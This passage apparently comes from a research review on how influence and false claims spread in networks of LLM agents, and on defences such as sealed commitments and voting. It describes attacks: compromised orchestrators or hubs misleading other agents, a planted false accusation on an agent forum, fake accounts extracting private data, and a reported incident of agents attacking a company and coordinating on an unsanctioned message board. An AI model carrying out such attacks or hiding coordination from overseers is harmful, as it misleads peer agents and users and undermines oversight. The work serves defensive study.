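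where $m$ is the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second, $\beta$ is the strength of conformity and $h$ is the model's own bias. If conformity is strong and the bias is small, a majority can sustain itself even for the opinion the model likes less. In one experiment with Gemma 3 27B, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which moved the population to the opinion it would not normally have chosen. It stayed there after they removed the stubborn agents. On renewable energy, where the model's bias was stronger, the population returned to its original view even after exposure to 225 stubborn agents.

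### Bridges between groups

Passaro and colleagues ranked agents by degree, so their results don't show how well an attacker would do at a bridge with few links. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) give some indirect evidence in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*. They ran 432 naming games with 16 live Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on eight networks. Every agent had three neighbours, so differences in degree can't explain the results.

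In all eight networks, agents with higher betweenness matched their partners less often. On a scale from 0 to 1, a betweenness 0.1 higher went with a success rate about 7 percentage points lower when agents remembered ten meetings, and about 5 points lower when they remembered two. An agent that bridges two groups hears a different word from each, and a longer memory keeps more of these conflicting results. Agents in tightly linked neighbourhoods matched their partners more often because their neighbours kept repeating the same word.

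High betweenness is therefore a disadvantage for an honest agent that is trying to fit in. None of the agents was an attacker, though, and a committed agent doesn't try to match anyone. Its influence could still be limited, because each of its neighbours has two other neighbours, who may keep reinforcing the local word.

### Why studies disagree about dense networks

When Passaro and colleagues placed committed agents at random, complete graphs were harder to tip than sparse networks for most models. The table shows median critical fractions:

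| Model | Overturning the strong word: four links each | Strong word: complete graph | Overturning the weak word: four links each | Weak word: complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 16.6% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | 12.8% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2% | 43.5% | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% | 23.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Llama's strong words showed the opposite pattern, and the network made no significant difference to its weak ones. For the rule-based game, Zhang, Lim and Szymanski calculated in *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (2013) that the critical fraction falls from 10% in a complete graph to 5% when agents have four links on average.

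Several studies found dense networks more vulnerable to false claims. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues made one of six GPT-3.5 agents give wrong answers to 500 exam questions that the group normally got right. They started with a complete graph and removed links until only a chain was left, which reduced the error's effect on the group's answer by up to 19%. Their measure gives less weight to agents with many links, so it probably understates the difference. But the complete graph also benefited most when one agent received the right answer to a question that the group normally got wrong.

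These findings conflict less than they seem to, because extra links have different effects in the two settings. In the naming game, the average agent has two meetings per round however many neighbours it has, so extra links spread the same number of meetings over more partners. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, an agent reads the answers of all its neighbours, so each extra link adds a message. Niu and colleagues simulated the second setting with 32 agents and a fixed exposure per link. As the number of links per agent rose from 16 to 30, the chance that a false claim spread to at least seven agents rose from 4.6% to 19.6%.

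Agents also take more persuading in the naming game than in the contagion model. In the contagion model, one message can be enough to switch an agent, and neighbours with the right answer don't switch it back. In the naming game, an agent that remembers five matches usually needs several mismatches close together before it switches, and later meetings can switch it back.

A simplified example shows why this favours attackers in sparse networks. Suppose 5% of agents are committed, everyone else still says the old word, and an honest agent switches if at least three of its last five partners said the new one. In a large complete graph, every honest agent has about a 0.12% chance of switching. If each agent has only four neighbours, most honest agents have no committed neighbour and can't switch yet. But about 17% have exactly one, which they meet a quarter of the time, so they have about a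 10% chance of switching. Counting the few agents with two or more committed neighbours, the average chance is about 2.5%, roughly 20 times as high as in the complete graph. The agents that switch then reinforce each other and make their other neighbours more likely to switch. Zhang and colleagues found such blocks of agreeing neighbours in sparse networks.

Sharing posts on social media falls between the two cases. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 agents that saw how many of their contacts had shared a political post and decided whether to share it too. Agents couldn't undo a share, and those that hadn't shared the post decided again whenever more of their contacts did. For three of four posts, reaching half the population took a smaller starting group when agents had an average of five contacts than when they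 had two.

The exception was a post about gun rights. An agent with three contacts shared it 82% of the time after one of them had, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. When agents had an average of two contacts, about 3% of them had to start sharing this post for it to reach half the population, compared with 6% when the average was five. One sharer is a smaller fraction of an agent's contacts when the agent has more of them, so extra links can dilute the sharer's effect. More links help a claim spread only if the added exposure outweighs this dilution.

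Baumann and Starnini also found that the effect of a given fraction of sharers depended on how many contacts an agent had. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. The lookup tables in the naming game give the same response for a hub and an agent with four links if they have the same memory. That is correct for agents that see only their last five meetings, but the critical fractions may be quite different for agents that can see what all their neighbours are doing.

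## Where hubs come from in working systems

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the network and so decided which agents would be hubs. In working systems, developers create some hubs deliberately by putting one agent in charge of others. A database or message board that every agent reads also acts as a hub, although it isn't an agent. Hubs can also form when agents choose their own contacts, or when some agents get more attention than others with the same number of links.

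### Hubs by design

Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task into parts, assigns them to other agents and collects the results. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests why developers like this arrangement. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like software tools, with well-defined requests and replies, and stumble when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. An orchestrator provides that hierarchy, but it also sits at the centre of a star network. In tests by Abedini and colleagues, a single attacker in that position misled about two thirds of the honest agents.

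An orchestrator can also mislead a worker without contradicting anything the worker believes, because it writes the other agents' assignments. For example, if it leaves the faulty file out of a code review, the reviewer will honestly report that the code is fine. The opinion models leave out this kind of influence.

A summarizer condenses a long discussion for agents that can't read all of it. Those agents know the discussion only through the summary, so the summarizer controls what they learn from it even if it never states an opinion. A final reviewer decides what the team outputs. If no other agent reads its verdicts, its influence weight in the DeGroot model is zero, yet it determines the result. An aggregator can also determine the result with zero influence weight, and it remains a hub even if all the agents answer separately.

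An attacker may not need inside knowledge to find these agents, because outsiders can sometimes infer a system's topology from its messages.

### Shared records

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that had both an orchestrator and a shared record. The team reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The developers told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask it if a task was unclear. The developers imposed no other structure. As designed, this is a star network, in which the lead is on the path between all 498,501 pairs of helpers.

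But the agents also used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. In an earlier project, when Anthropic first tried to produce the proof, its agents lost track of what had been done and stopped collaborating effectively until the researchers moved them to a platform that recorded which statements still needed a proof.

Any agent that can write to a shared database can reach every agent that reads it. In the 1,000-agent team, a helper's only assigned contact was the lead, yet a note in the database could reach all 999 other agents in one step. The database turns a star network into something close to a complete graph. An attacker who compromised an ordinary helper could therefore have nearly the same reach as the lead, though not the same authority. A note also stays in the database, so it can mislead agents that read it hours later, when the compromised helper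 may no longer be running.

The team's safeguards covered what the agents could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection. A classifier screened the agents' shell commands and file edits before they took effect, and a separate monitor later reviewed everything the team did. The agents reached the database from the shell, so the classifier also screened the commands that wrote to it. All requests to the database and the code repository passed through a single gateway outside the sandboxes, which made the gateway another hub, and one that was useful to the defenders.

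The task was probably the best protection against false claims. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a grader checked each submitted proof. A false note could have wasted a lot of work, but it couldn't have made an invalid proof pass. A team that writes a market analysis or a legal summary has no comparable check, so a false note could end up in the final product.

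A shared record can become a hub without anyone planning it. In July 2026, during an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Attacks on a live network

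Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on several GPT models and had weeks of shared history. They could post on a public forum, send direct messages, trade goods and vote on each other's posts. Agents with low scores lost access to some tools.

In one test, the attacker got one agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The accuser wrote 108 of them, and the other 41 averaged between four and five each. Some invented supporting details. One agent objected and got more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted anything, and nothing in the thread linked it to the attacker.

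The forum put the accusation in front of everyone, and the votes and comments kept it visible. Together they gave an agent with no special position in the network the reach of a hub. A single case can't separate the effect of the votes from that of the first agent's reputation.

In another test, an attacker used three fake accounts to contact an agent about the same invented matter, and each account named the other two as independent sources. Many agents tried to verify the story by asking accounts that the attacker controlled, and then disclosed private information. The attacker had become the victim's only source on this question, like the hub of a star network with the victim at its edge.

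Some attacks did not need a hub. In a group of six agents, one malicious message reached all six because each recipient disclosed private data and forwarded the message to another agent it chose. The message circulated for more than twelve minutes and stopped only when agents hit limits on how much they could do. If every recipient forwards a message, it will spread through almost any connected network, and position affects little more than the route. Microsoft Research also saw a small fraction of agents adopt security-related habits, which limited how far attacks spread.

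### Networks that agents form themselves

On the forum, posts that got attention attracted more of it. Network researchers call a similar pattern among agents preferential attachment: agents with many connections become more likely to gain new ones. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) looked for it in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*.

Each of their networks started with four unconnected agents, two of each of two types, and grew over 100 steps. The types differed in their language model, their instructions or both. In each step:

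1. A control program brought together pairs of agents, often including a newcomer.
2. In each pair, one agent wrote a message to persuade the other to connect.
3. The receiving agent decided how much communication to accept, in terms of message length, extra rounds of discussion and reasoning effort.
4. The program scaled these amounts so that every step added the same total to the network.

Part of the preferential attachment was built into the program's first step, which chose a type of agent before choosing an individual and favoured types that had already communicated more. If half the agents belonged to a type that had received 70% of all communication, that type could supply up to 70% of the receivers in the next step. Zhang and Krishnamurthy justify this on the grounds that agents in a large network have limited visibility and can't consider everyone. The same rule applies to both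 types, so it can widen a gap between them but doesn't explain why one type repeatedly became more central. The program also picks agents of the chosen type at random, so an agent's own popularity doesn't bring it more encounters. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which types become central than about whether a single agent can keep gaining connections until it becomes a giant hub.

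Early steps count for more than later ones. Every step adds the same amount of communication, so the tenth step makes up a tenth of the total so far and the hundredth only a hundredth. A type that falls behind early therefore needs many good steps to catch up. The researchers prove that each type's share eventually settles at a single value, but they do so by assuming that the process has only one stable equilibrium, which is most of what needs to be shown.

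Stronger models usually became more central. This was true of GPT-4.1 against GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3 70B against Llama 3.1 8B. But an agent's instructions could matter more than its model's capability. When all agents ran on the same model, those told to explain answers became more central than those told to verify them, and agents arguing for a position became more central than those arguing against it. These gaps persisted even when the verifiers and opponents ran on the stronger model, which the researchers call a glass-ceiling effect.

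This pattern is worrying for security because the agents meant to catch false claims have the least influence. But the measure probably exaggerates the pattern. Influence here means the communication an agent type sends divided by the communication it receives, and agents that explain would be expected to send more than agents that check.

To see how information spread, Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze the finished networks and ran five rounds of communication on each of 50 questions. They report that false claims from central agents spread faster and further, while those from peripheral agents often stayed contained, and that true evidence also spread better from the centre. They give no figures for this comparison, and their plots instead compare two kinds of network. When the more reliable agents were central, the share of correct answers rose over the five rounds and the share of hallucinations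 (false claims that a model makes up) fell. The opposite happened when the less reliable agents were central.

When the researchers also weakened the links from the favoured type of agent to the other type, truthfulness improved modestly if the favoured agents were the less reliable ones and fell if they were the more reliable ones. An unequal network can therefore help a group, as long as its hubs are usually right and no attacker has compromised them.

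### Equal links, unequal attention

Many systems combine a strong model with cheaper ones, and agents of many kinds meet on Moltbook, a social network with no human members. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied whose view such a mixed group adopts. They used a version of the naming game in which a random speaker says one of three meaningless labels and a random listener stores it. Each group had 24 agents, eight from each of three models in the same family. Each agent's memory started with 20 copies of its own model's label. No agent had a better position than any other, and no label was correct.

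In all seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest's. In groups with two models, the stronger model's label won 67% of trials for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, the win rates were 39%, 36% and 25%, close to the one third expected by chance.

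Minegishi and colleagues describe the process with an equation in which each label $k$ has a strength $w_k$, set by the model that started with it:

$$\frac{dx_k}{d\tau} = x_k\Big(w_k x_k - \sum_l w_l x_l^2\Big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the label's share of what the agents say, and $\tau$ is the number of times the agents' memories have been renewed. A label's share grows if that share multiplied by the label's strength is above the group's average. For the three Gemma 4 models, the fitted strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If the three labels start with equal shares, the equation gives growth rates of about 13%, 5% and −18% per renewal at that point. The strongest model's label won 78% of these trials.

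Stronger models have a limited advantage. When agents use only the strongest and weakest Gemma labels, the equation predicts that the weaker model's label wins if it makes up more than about 58% of what the agents say. A strong model can therefore tip an evenly divided group, but the equation predicts that a lone strong agent has little chance against an established majority.

The reason seems to be that models with a high strength repeat the most common label in their memory more often than its share would suggest. They keep saying their own label for longer while other labels enter their memory, and this stubbornness gives them more influence, as it does in the DeGroot model. The researchers suspect that larger models do this because they are better at picking up patterns from their context. In a mixed team, an attacker would probably gain most by compromising the agent that runs on the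 model with the highest strength, even if every agent has the same links.

*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what an agent could read from what actually influences it. Each source $j$ gets a score $s_{ij}$, which combines how much agent $i$ sees of it with how central it is in the network. The source's share of agent $i$'s attention is then

$$C_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}}$$

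where $\beta$ is the width of attention (and has nothing to do with the adoption rate in the contagion model). Suppose an agent hears five peers, and one of them, the attacker, scores twice as high as each of the others. With $\beta = 3$, the attacker gets 24% of the agent's attention, not much more than an equal share. With $\beta = 1$ it gets 33%, and with $\beta = 0.3$ it gets 72%.

Narrow attention can create a hub in a complete graph, and a map of the links would not show it. In the six-agent example with a susceptibility of 0.6, an attacker that gets equal attention accounts for 23% of the average honest agent's final opinion. If it gets 72% of everyone's attention, its share rises to 52%, close to the 60% it would have at the centre of a star.

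Liu and colleagues measure the harm to the group by an effective sample size, $1/\sum_i q_i^2$, where $q_i$ is agent $i$'s weight in the group's estimate. This is the number of independent agents whose plain average would be equally accurate. If attention is narrow enough and one source scores highest for every other agent, the effective sample size is at most 8, however large the group is. Wide attention removes the harm completely only if links run both ways and all agents have the same number of them. In a star of 1,000 agents, their formula gives an effective sample size of about 4 even with the widest attention, because the centre still holds half the weight.

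The researchers tested these predictions with language models and found the same shift from copying to pooling information as attention widened. However, they set the width themselves by choosing which peers' messages each agent saw. The experiments therefore show how narrow attention affects a group, but not how narrow a model's attention is when it can read every peer's messages.

### When influence follows competence

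Unequal attention would be an advantage if the best-informed agent always received the most. The experiments by Bause and colleagues, in which influence mainly followed relative confidence, raise the question of when this helps. They prove that a discussion beats its best single member on average if

$$\text{specialization gain} + \text{diversity} > \text{routing regret}$$

The specialization gain is how much the error would fall if the group used the best agent for each question instead of always using the agent that is best overall. Diversity is the benefit of averaging different opinions. Routing regret is the extra error from giving influence to agents that aren't the best on the question at hand.

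For example, suppose two agents each know one half of a subject. On the researchers' error scale, which runs from 0 to 2, each scores 0.1 on its own half and 0.5 on the other, so either agent alone averages 0.3. If the more confident agent decides each answer, and that agent is always the one that knows the topic, the group averages 0.1. Now add a compromised agent that gives wrong answers with complete certainty, each of which scores 2. It needs to decide only about 11% of the questions to push the group's average error above the 0.3 that either original agent averages alone.

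## Keeping agents apart until they commit

An attacker that sounds certain can sway other agents only if they read its messages before they settle on an answer. One defence is to delay messages between agents until each agent has answered alone and committed to its answer. Committing means recording the answer so that nobody can change it unnoticed.

### The procedure

1. Every agent gets the same question in a separate context, with no messages from peers and no access to a shared record.
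2. Each agent writes an answer and seals it.
3. Once all the answers are in, or a deadline has passed, the system reveals them simultaneously.
4. The group votes on the sealed answers, or holds one round of discussion and then votes. In both cases the sealed answers stay on record, so anyone can see which agents changed their minds.

Ordinary debate systems already include the first step. In the standard form that *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes, each agent first answers independently, then sees everyone's answers in each later round, and votes at the end. These systems count only the final answers, while this procedure also keeps the initial ones.

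If everyone trusts the software that passes the messages, it can simply hold the answers back. Agents from different companies may have no operator that they all trust, but they can use a hash commitment instead. A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns any text into a short string. In practice, nobody can recover a hard-to-guess text from its string or find two texts with the same string. The software around agent $i$ computes and publishes

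$$c_i = H(\text{name}_i,\ \text{question},\ \text{answer}_i,\ \text{salt}_i)$$

where the salt is a long random number. After all the strings have appeared, each agent publishes its answer and salt, and the others recompute the hash to check that it matches. Without the salt, a peer could hash all four options of a multiple-choice question and see which one fits. Without the name, an attacker could publish another agent's string as its own and later copy that agent's answer and salt too.

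A hash commitment stops an agent from copying its peers or changing its answer after seeing theirs, but not from committing to a lie or coordinating with others beforehand through a different channel. An attacker could also see the other answers and then refuse to reveal its own, so the group needs to decide in advance how to treat missing answers.

Two proposals use such commitments for AI models that grade other models. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) has each evaluator commit to a score and a salt, to limit copying. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) uses the commitment to lock a judge's opinion before anyone reveals which model the judge graded.

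Keeping agents apart is different from sandboxing them. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the boundary between agents, which messages cross, from the boundary where an agent's decisions become real actions. A sandbox protects only the second. The 1,000 agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem were sandboxed, but they could still mislead each other through their shared database. Conversely, an agent with full internet access can answer without hearing from its peers.

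### Seven agents and a vote

Suppose seven agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least four of them are:

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7} \binom{7}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{7-k} = 0.967$$

If an attacker makes one of the seven agents always answer wrongly, the majority is right only when at least four of the six honest agents are right, which happens 90.1% of the time.

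Suppose the other six see the compromised agent's answer first, and each copies it with probability 0.6. An honest agent is then right only if it doesn't copy and its own answer is right. The probability of this is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, so the majority is right 8.7% of the time.

| | Sealed answers | Six agents each copy the seventh with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven honest | 96.7% | 81.7% |
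| The seventh always wrong | 90.1% | 8.7% |

Copying lowers accuracy even without an attacker. The group's accuracy is then 81.7%, barely better than one agent's, because most members repeat the same answer. An attacker lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points when answers are sealed, compared with 73 when the other agents copy it.

Sealing limits each compromised agent to one vote, which is little help against an attacker who controls several. Accuracy falls to 73.7% with two compromised agents and 41.0% with three. With four, the attacker decides every question.

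### Errors the agents already share

The calculation assumes independent errors, but copies of one model tend to make the same choices even when they work separately. Anthropic had 30 agents running on the same model start building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created code branches with the same name.

A simple way to model this is to suppose that on a share $c$ of questions, all the honest agents give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. On the other questions, they err independently. With seven honest agents, the majority is right with probability $0.8c + 0.967(1-c)$. If $c$ is 0.5, that is 88.3%, or 85.1% with one compromised agent. Even with an unlimited number of honest agents, the majority would be right only 90% of the time.

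Hiding agents' answers from one another until they commit can't remove errors that the agents would make anyway. Using different models should help, though perhaps less than hoped. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that models gave the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict, especially the more accurate models.

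Seven sealed answers may repeat the same falsehood if an orchestrator puts a false premise in the question or if all the agents read the same poisoned web page.

### Cascades and herding

Agents that see each other's choices can lose independence even if all of them reason well. In 1992, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described how this happens in an information cascade. Suppose the seven agents answer one after another, and each has private evidence that points to the right answer 80% of the time. If the first two say yes, the third should also say yes even if its own evidence points to no, because it can infer two pieces of evidence for yes and has only one against. Its answer therefore reveals nothing about its own evidence, and every later agent is in the same position.

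If an agent follows its own evidence when the evidence is evenly balanced, the first two agents are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. Otherwise their answers cancel out, and the next two agents effectively start again. The majority of the seven is right 93.7% of the time, compared with 96.7% for sealed answers. A compromised agent that answers first lowers the figure to 74.1%, while one that answers last lowers it only to 91.0%. The first agent to answer therefore acts as a hub, and sealing the answers removes this advantage.

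*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested for herding in populations of language models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some populations saw no earlier recommendations, while others saw how many each song had so far, with the songs in random order or ranked by popularity. The study used 168,480 agents across 13 models.

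For every model, agents that saw the counts collectively chose differently from those that didn't. In populations of 720 that saw ranked lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, and this was true of all 13 models. Models that reason before answering generally herded less.

With ranked lists, the models moved on average about four times as far from their independent choices as people did, and with unranked counts, nine times as far. The comparison is rough because the people were from an older experiment in which they could download the songs. None of the agents was an attacker, but the results suggest that an attacker would gain most by compromising agents that choose early.

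Research on people's estimates supports the same conclusion. Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that social influence made people's answers less diverse without improving the group's estimate, as Ni and Zou recount in *Silent Dissent* (2026). Becker and colleagues found a modest improvement in groups where everyone had four neighbours, so influence sometimes helps. But the answers are then no longer independent, so agreement among them is weaker evidence.

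Fadel and colleagues measured how much of the lost diversity comes from interaction. They gave 25 agents different personas and starting views and had them discuss contested topics for ten rounds. In matching solo runs, the same agents reread only their own earlier text. The groups ended with less varied opinions than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. In 53 of the group runs, every agent that held a view ended up on the same side.

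The solo agents also lost an average of 44% of the variance in their opinions, so keeping agents apart preserves only part of their diversity. This is a reason to seal an agent's first answer before the agent has rewritten it many times. The researchers tried three sets of prompt changes meant to preserve disagreement, but these mostly delayed the loss by about one round. All the models were small. The topics had no correct answers, so the study couldn't measure whether the lost diversity made the groups less accurate.

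Isolation also protects agents from bad examples. Vaid found that a teammate's cheat spreads even after a reviewer has rejected it, so a review can come too late if other agents have already seen the work.

### Voting against debate

If agents only vote, they can't learn from each other. *Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to think that this often does little harm. In its model, each agent treats its peers' answers as evidence and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. If an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average of its neighbours' beliefs, debate leaves it unchanged on average, which makes the belief a martingale (a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value). For example, an agent that is right 80% of the time and sees answers from six equally good peers will see 4.8 right answers out of six on average, which is also 80%.

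The beliefs measured in the study's experiments also stayed essentially flat during debate, and the study concludes that most of the gain from debate comes from the majority vote. If the seven agents debate until they all agree, and the average share of right answers stays at 80%, the agreed answer is right 80% of the time, while a majority vote on their first answers is right 96.7% of the time. If the minority instead always gives in to the majority, the debate produces the same result as the vote but takes more work.

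*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this theory alongside a proof that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The two are compatible because debate is neutral only if the agents are suitably alike. An agent with better evidence can improve the group if its peers recognise that the evidence is better. A compromised agent also differs from its peers, but it pulls them toward the wrong answer and never updates its own.

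In the experiment by Abedini and colleagues, a vote on the first answers would almost always have been right, because the honest agents could answer the questions. By the end of the discussion, an attacker at the hub had misled about two thirds of those agents.

If the agents talk after the reveal, each should be able to see its own first answer. Ni and Zou had models answer factual questions alone, then exposed them to three scripted peers that agreed on a wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the wrong answer on 8% of questions when it could still see its first answer. It switched on 89% when that answer was replaced with a note saying only that it had submitted one.

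Agents that give in to a majority may still retain part of their original reasoning. Ni and Zou looked in the models' internal activity for unstated reasoning steps, such as thinking of Spain when asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. In three of the four models, the original step was still clearly detectable in agents that gave in. This doesn't prove that they still believed their first answer, but it suggests that a unanimous final vote can overstate how much agents agree.

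### When agents have to talk

A vote works badly when no agent has enough information to answer. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four shared favoured the worse option, while the decisive facts were spread among individual agents. After a discussion, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

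Sealed answers would probably not help here, because most agents would base their choices on the misleading shared evidence. But most of the groups did worse than a coin toss even though they talked, so discussion doesn't guarantee that agents will share the decisive facts or that others will act on them.

A possible compromise is to let agents share evidence but hide their conclusions from each other until everyone has committed. A compromised agent could still plant a false fact, so it would help if several agents could observe the same thing. In another Anthropic experiment, a listener relied on partly overlapping reports from four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Overlapping reports therefore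 protect a group only if its models notice contradictions. Neither experiment combined shared evidence with hidden conclusions.

Agents that share a resource also need to communicate. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied teams in which each agent acted for a different user. In one test, 4 to 16 agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams running Claude Opus 5 reached 7% of the best achievable value when they couldn't message each other and 30% when they could. One agent acting for all the users reached 64%.

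In another test, agents placed group food orders and travel bookings in which one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of team runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But the request was in that agent's context when it placed the order or booking in only 47% to 67% of cases. The researchers then reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73.1% of failures with Opus 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% for plain reruns.

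In this case, many of the failures occurred because agents committed before reading what the others had written. The agents were answering different questions, so a vote could not have revealed that somebody wanted only a side dish.

When agents booked urgent appointments at a clinic, though, teams without direct messages did as well as or better than teams with them for four of five models. With Opus 5, teams without messages succeeded for 81.0% of patients, and teams with messages for 69.5%. The agents without messages still shared a calendar and patient notes, so the result supports limiting messages but is little evidence about complete isolation. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs on the group orders, at least one agent made an unsupported claim about a person, even though none of the agents was an attacker.

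### The price of resisting peers

Another option is to let agents talk but instruct them to resist wrong peers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested this on 23 models. Each model answered alone and then again after hearing from its peers. The study measured resistance, the share of right answers a model keeps when its peers all give the same wrong answer, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers are right.

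Four wrong peers reversed 22.8% of right answers on MMLU, 54.8% on a set of hard science questions and 71.0% on a test of factual recall. A single wrong peer reversed 11.2% on MMLU and 42.5% on factual recall, so the 60% copying rate in the seven-agent example describes an unusually influential hub. The example group would be right 76% of the time at a copying rate of 11.2% and 27% of the time at 42.5%, compared with 8.7% at 60%.

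The researchers tried six methods to increase resistance. Five of them asked for an immediate answer, and each increased resistance only by reducing receptivity. The strongest published method raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points, so it is worth using only if agents are right and face a unanimously wrong group almost twice as often as they are wrong and face a unanimously right one.

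In an honest group, an agent that disagrees with all its peers is normally the one that is wrong. Suppose an agent and its four peers are each right 80% of the time, independently. The agent is right while all four peers are wrong on 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.13% of questions. It is wrong while all four are right on 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 8.2%, which is 64 times as often. Making agents more resistant to their peers' answers would therefore make this group less accurate. More resistance makes sense mainly where an attacker controls most of what an agent hears, such as when the agent is at the edge of a star network with a compromised hub.

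The sixth method asked models to reason through the question before answering. On MMLU subjects where they could reliably work out the answer, this raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On the science questions and factual recall, it raised one and lowered the other, as the other five methods did. To reject bad advice and still accept good advice, a model needs some way to tell them apart.

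A sealed vote avoids this trade-off on questions that every agent can answer. Honest agents keep their own answers, and the group can outvote the agents that are wrong without persuading them.

### A figure that seems to count against isolation

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures measure the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, which the researchers estimated from records of the agents' activity. Because they are not ratios of failure rates, they are weaker evidence against keeping agents apart than they may seem.

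Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. It could not have been near 17, because single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, and a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often. Error amplification also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

The independent teams did perform worse than single agents with the same computing budget, succeeding 37.0% of the time. But their aggregator joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or counting votes, so right answers could not outvote wrong ones. The study therefore tested separation without the voting that makes it useful.

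*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows why that step matters. If each agent does a different part of a task and any uncorrected error spoils the result, a team of $n$ agents can fail up to $n$ times as often as one agent. Seven agents that are each right 80% of the time all get their parts right only 21% of the time, but they would be right 96.7% of the time if they voted on one question.

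### The aggregator becomes the hub

In the independent teams that Kim and colleagues studied, agents were linked only to the aggregator, not to each other. Isolating agents always shifts influence to an aggregator, because something has to combine their separate answers into one, and a compromised aggregator can ignore them all.

The risk is smallest when a fixed rule combines the answers. After a simultaneous reveal, anyone can count seven yes-or-no answers and check the result. The count needs no language model, so a persuasive answer gets no more weight than any other.

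Reports, plans and programs are harder to tally, so developers often have a language model compare or merge them. That model reads the compromised agent's text, so the attacker has to influence only that model. If it followed the compromised agent on one question in five and the majority on the rest, the group's accuracy would fall from 90.1% to 72.1%.

Developers can reduce this risk by asking agents for short answers in a fixed format and counting the answers before any model reads the reasoning. Several aggregators could also work separately, though this would take more computation. An aggregator can ignore extreme answers or give some agents less weight, but such rules need their own safeguards.

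### Which tasks suit isolation

Isolation works best when every agent has enough information to answer, the answers are easy to compare, and the agents' errors are reasonably independent. Suitable tasks include deciding whether a message is malicious, grading an answer, or choosing which of several tools to use. The benefit also depends on whether a group is worth using at all. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the journal version of the study by Kim and colleagues, found that the best predictor of whether a team helps is how well one agent does alone. Adding agents rarely helped once a single agent was good at the task.

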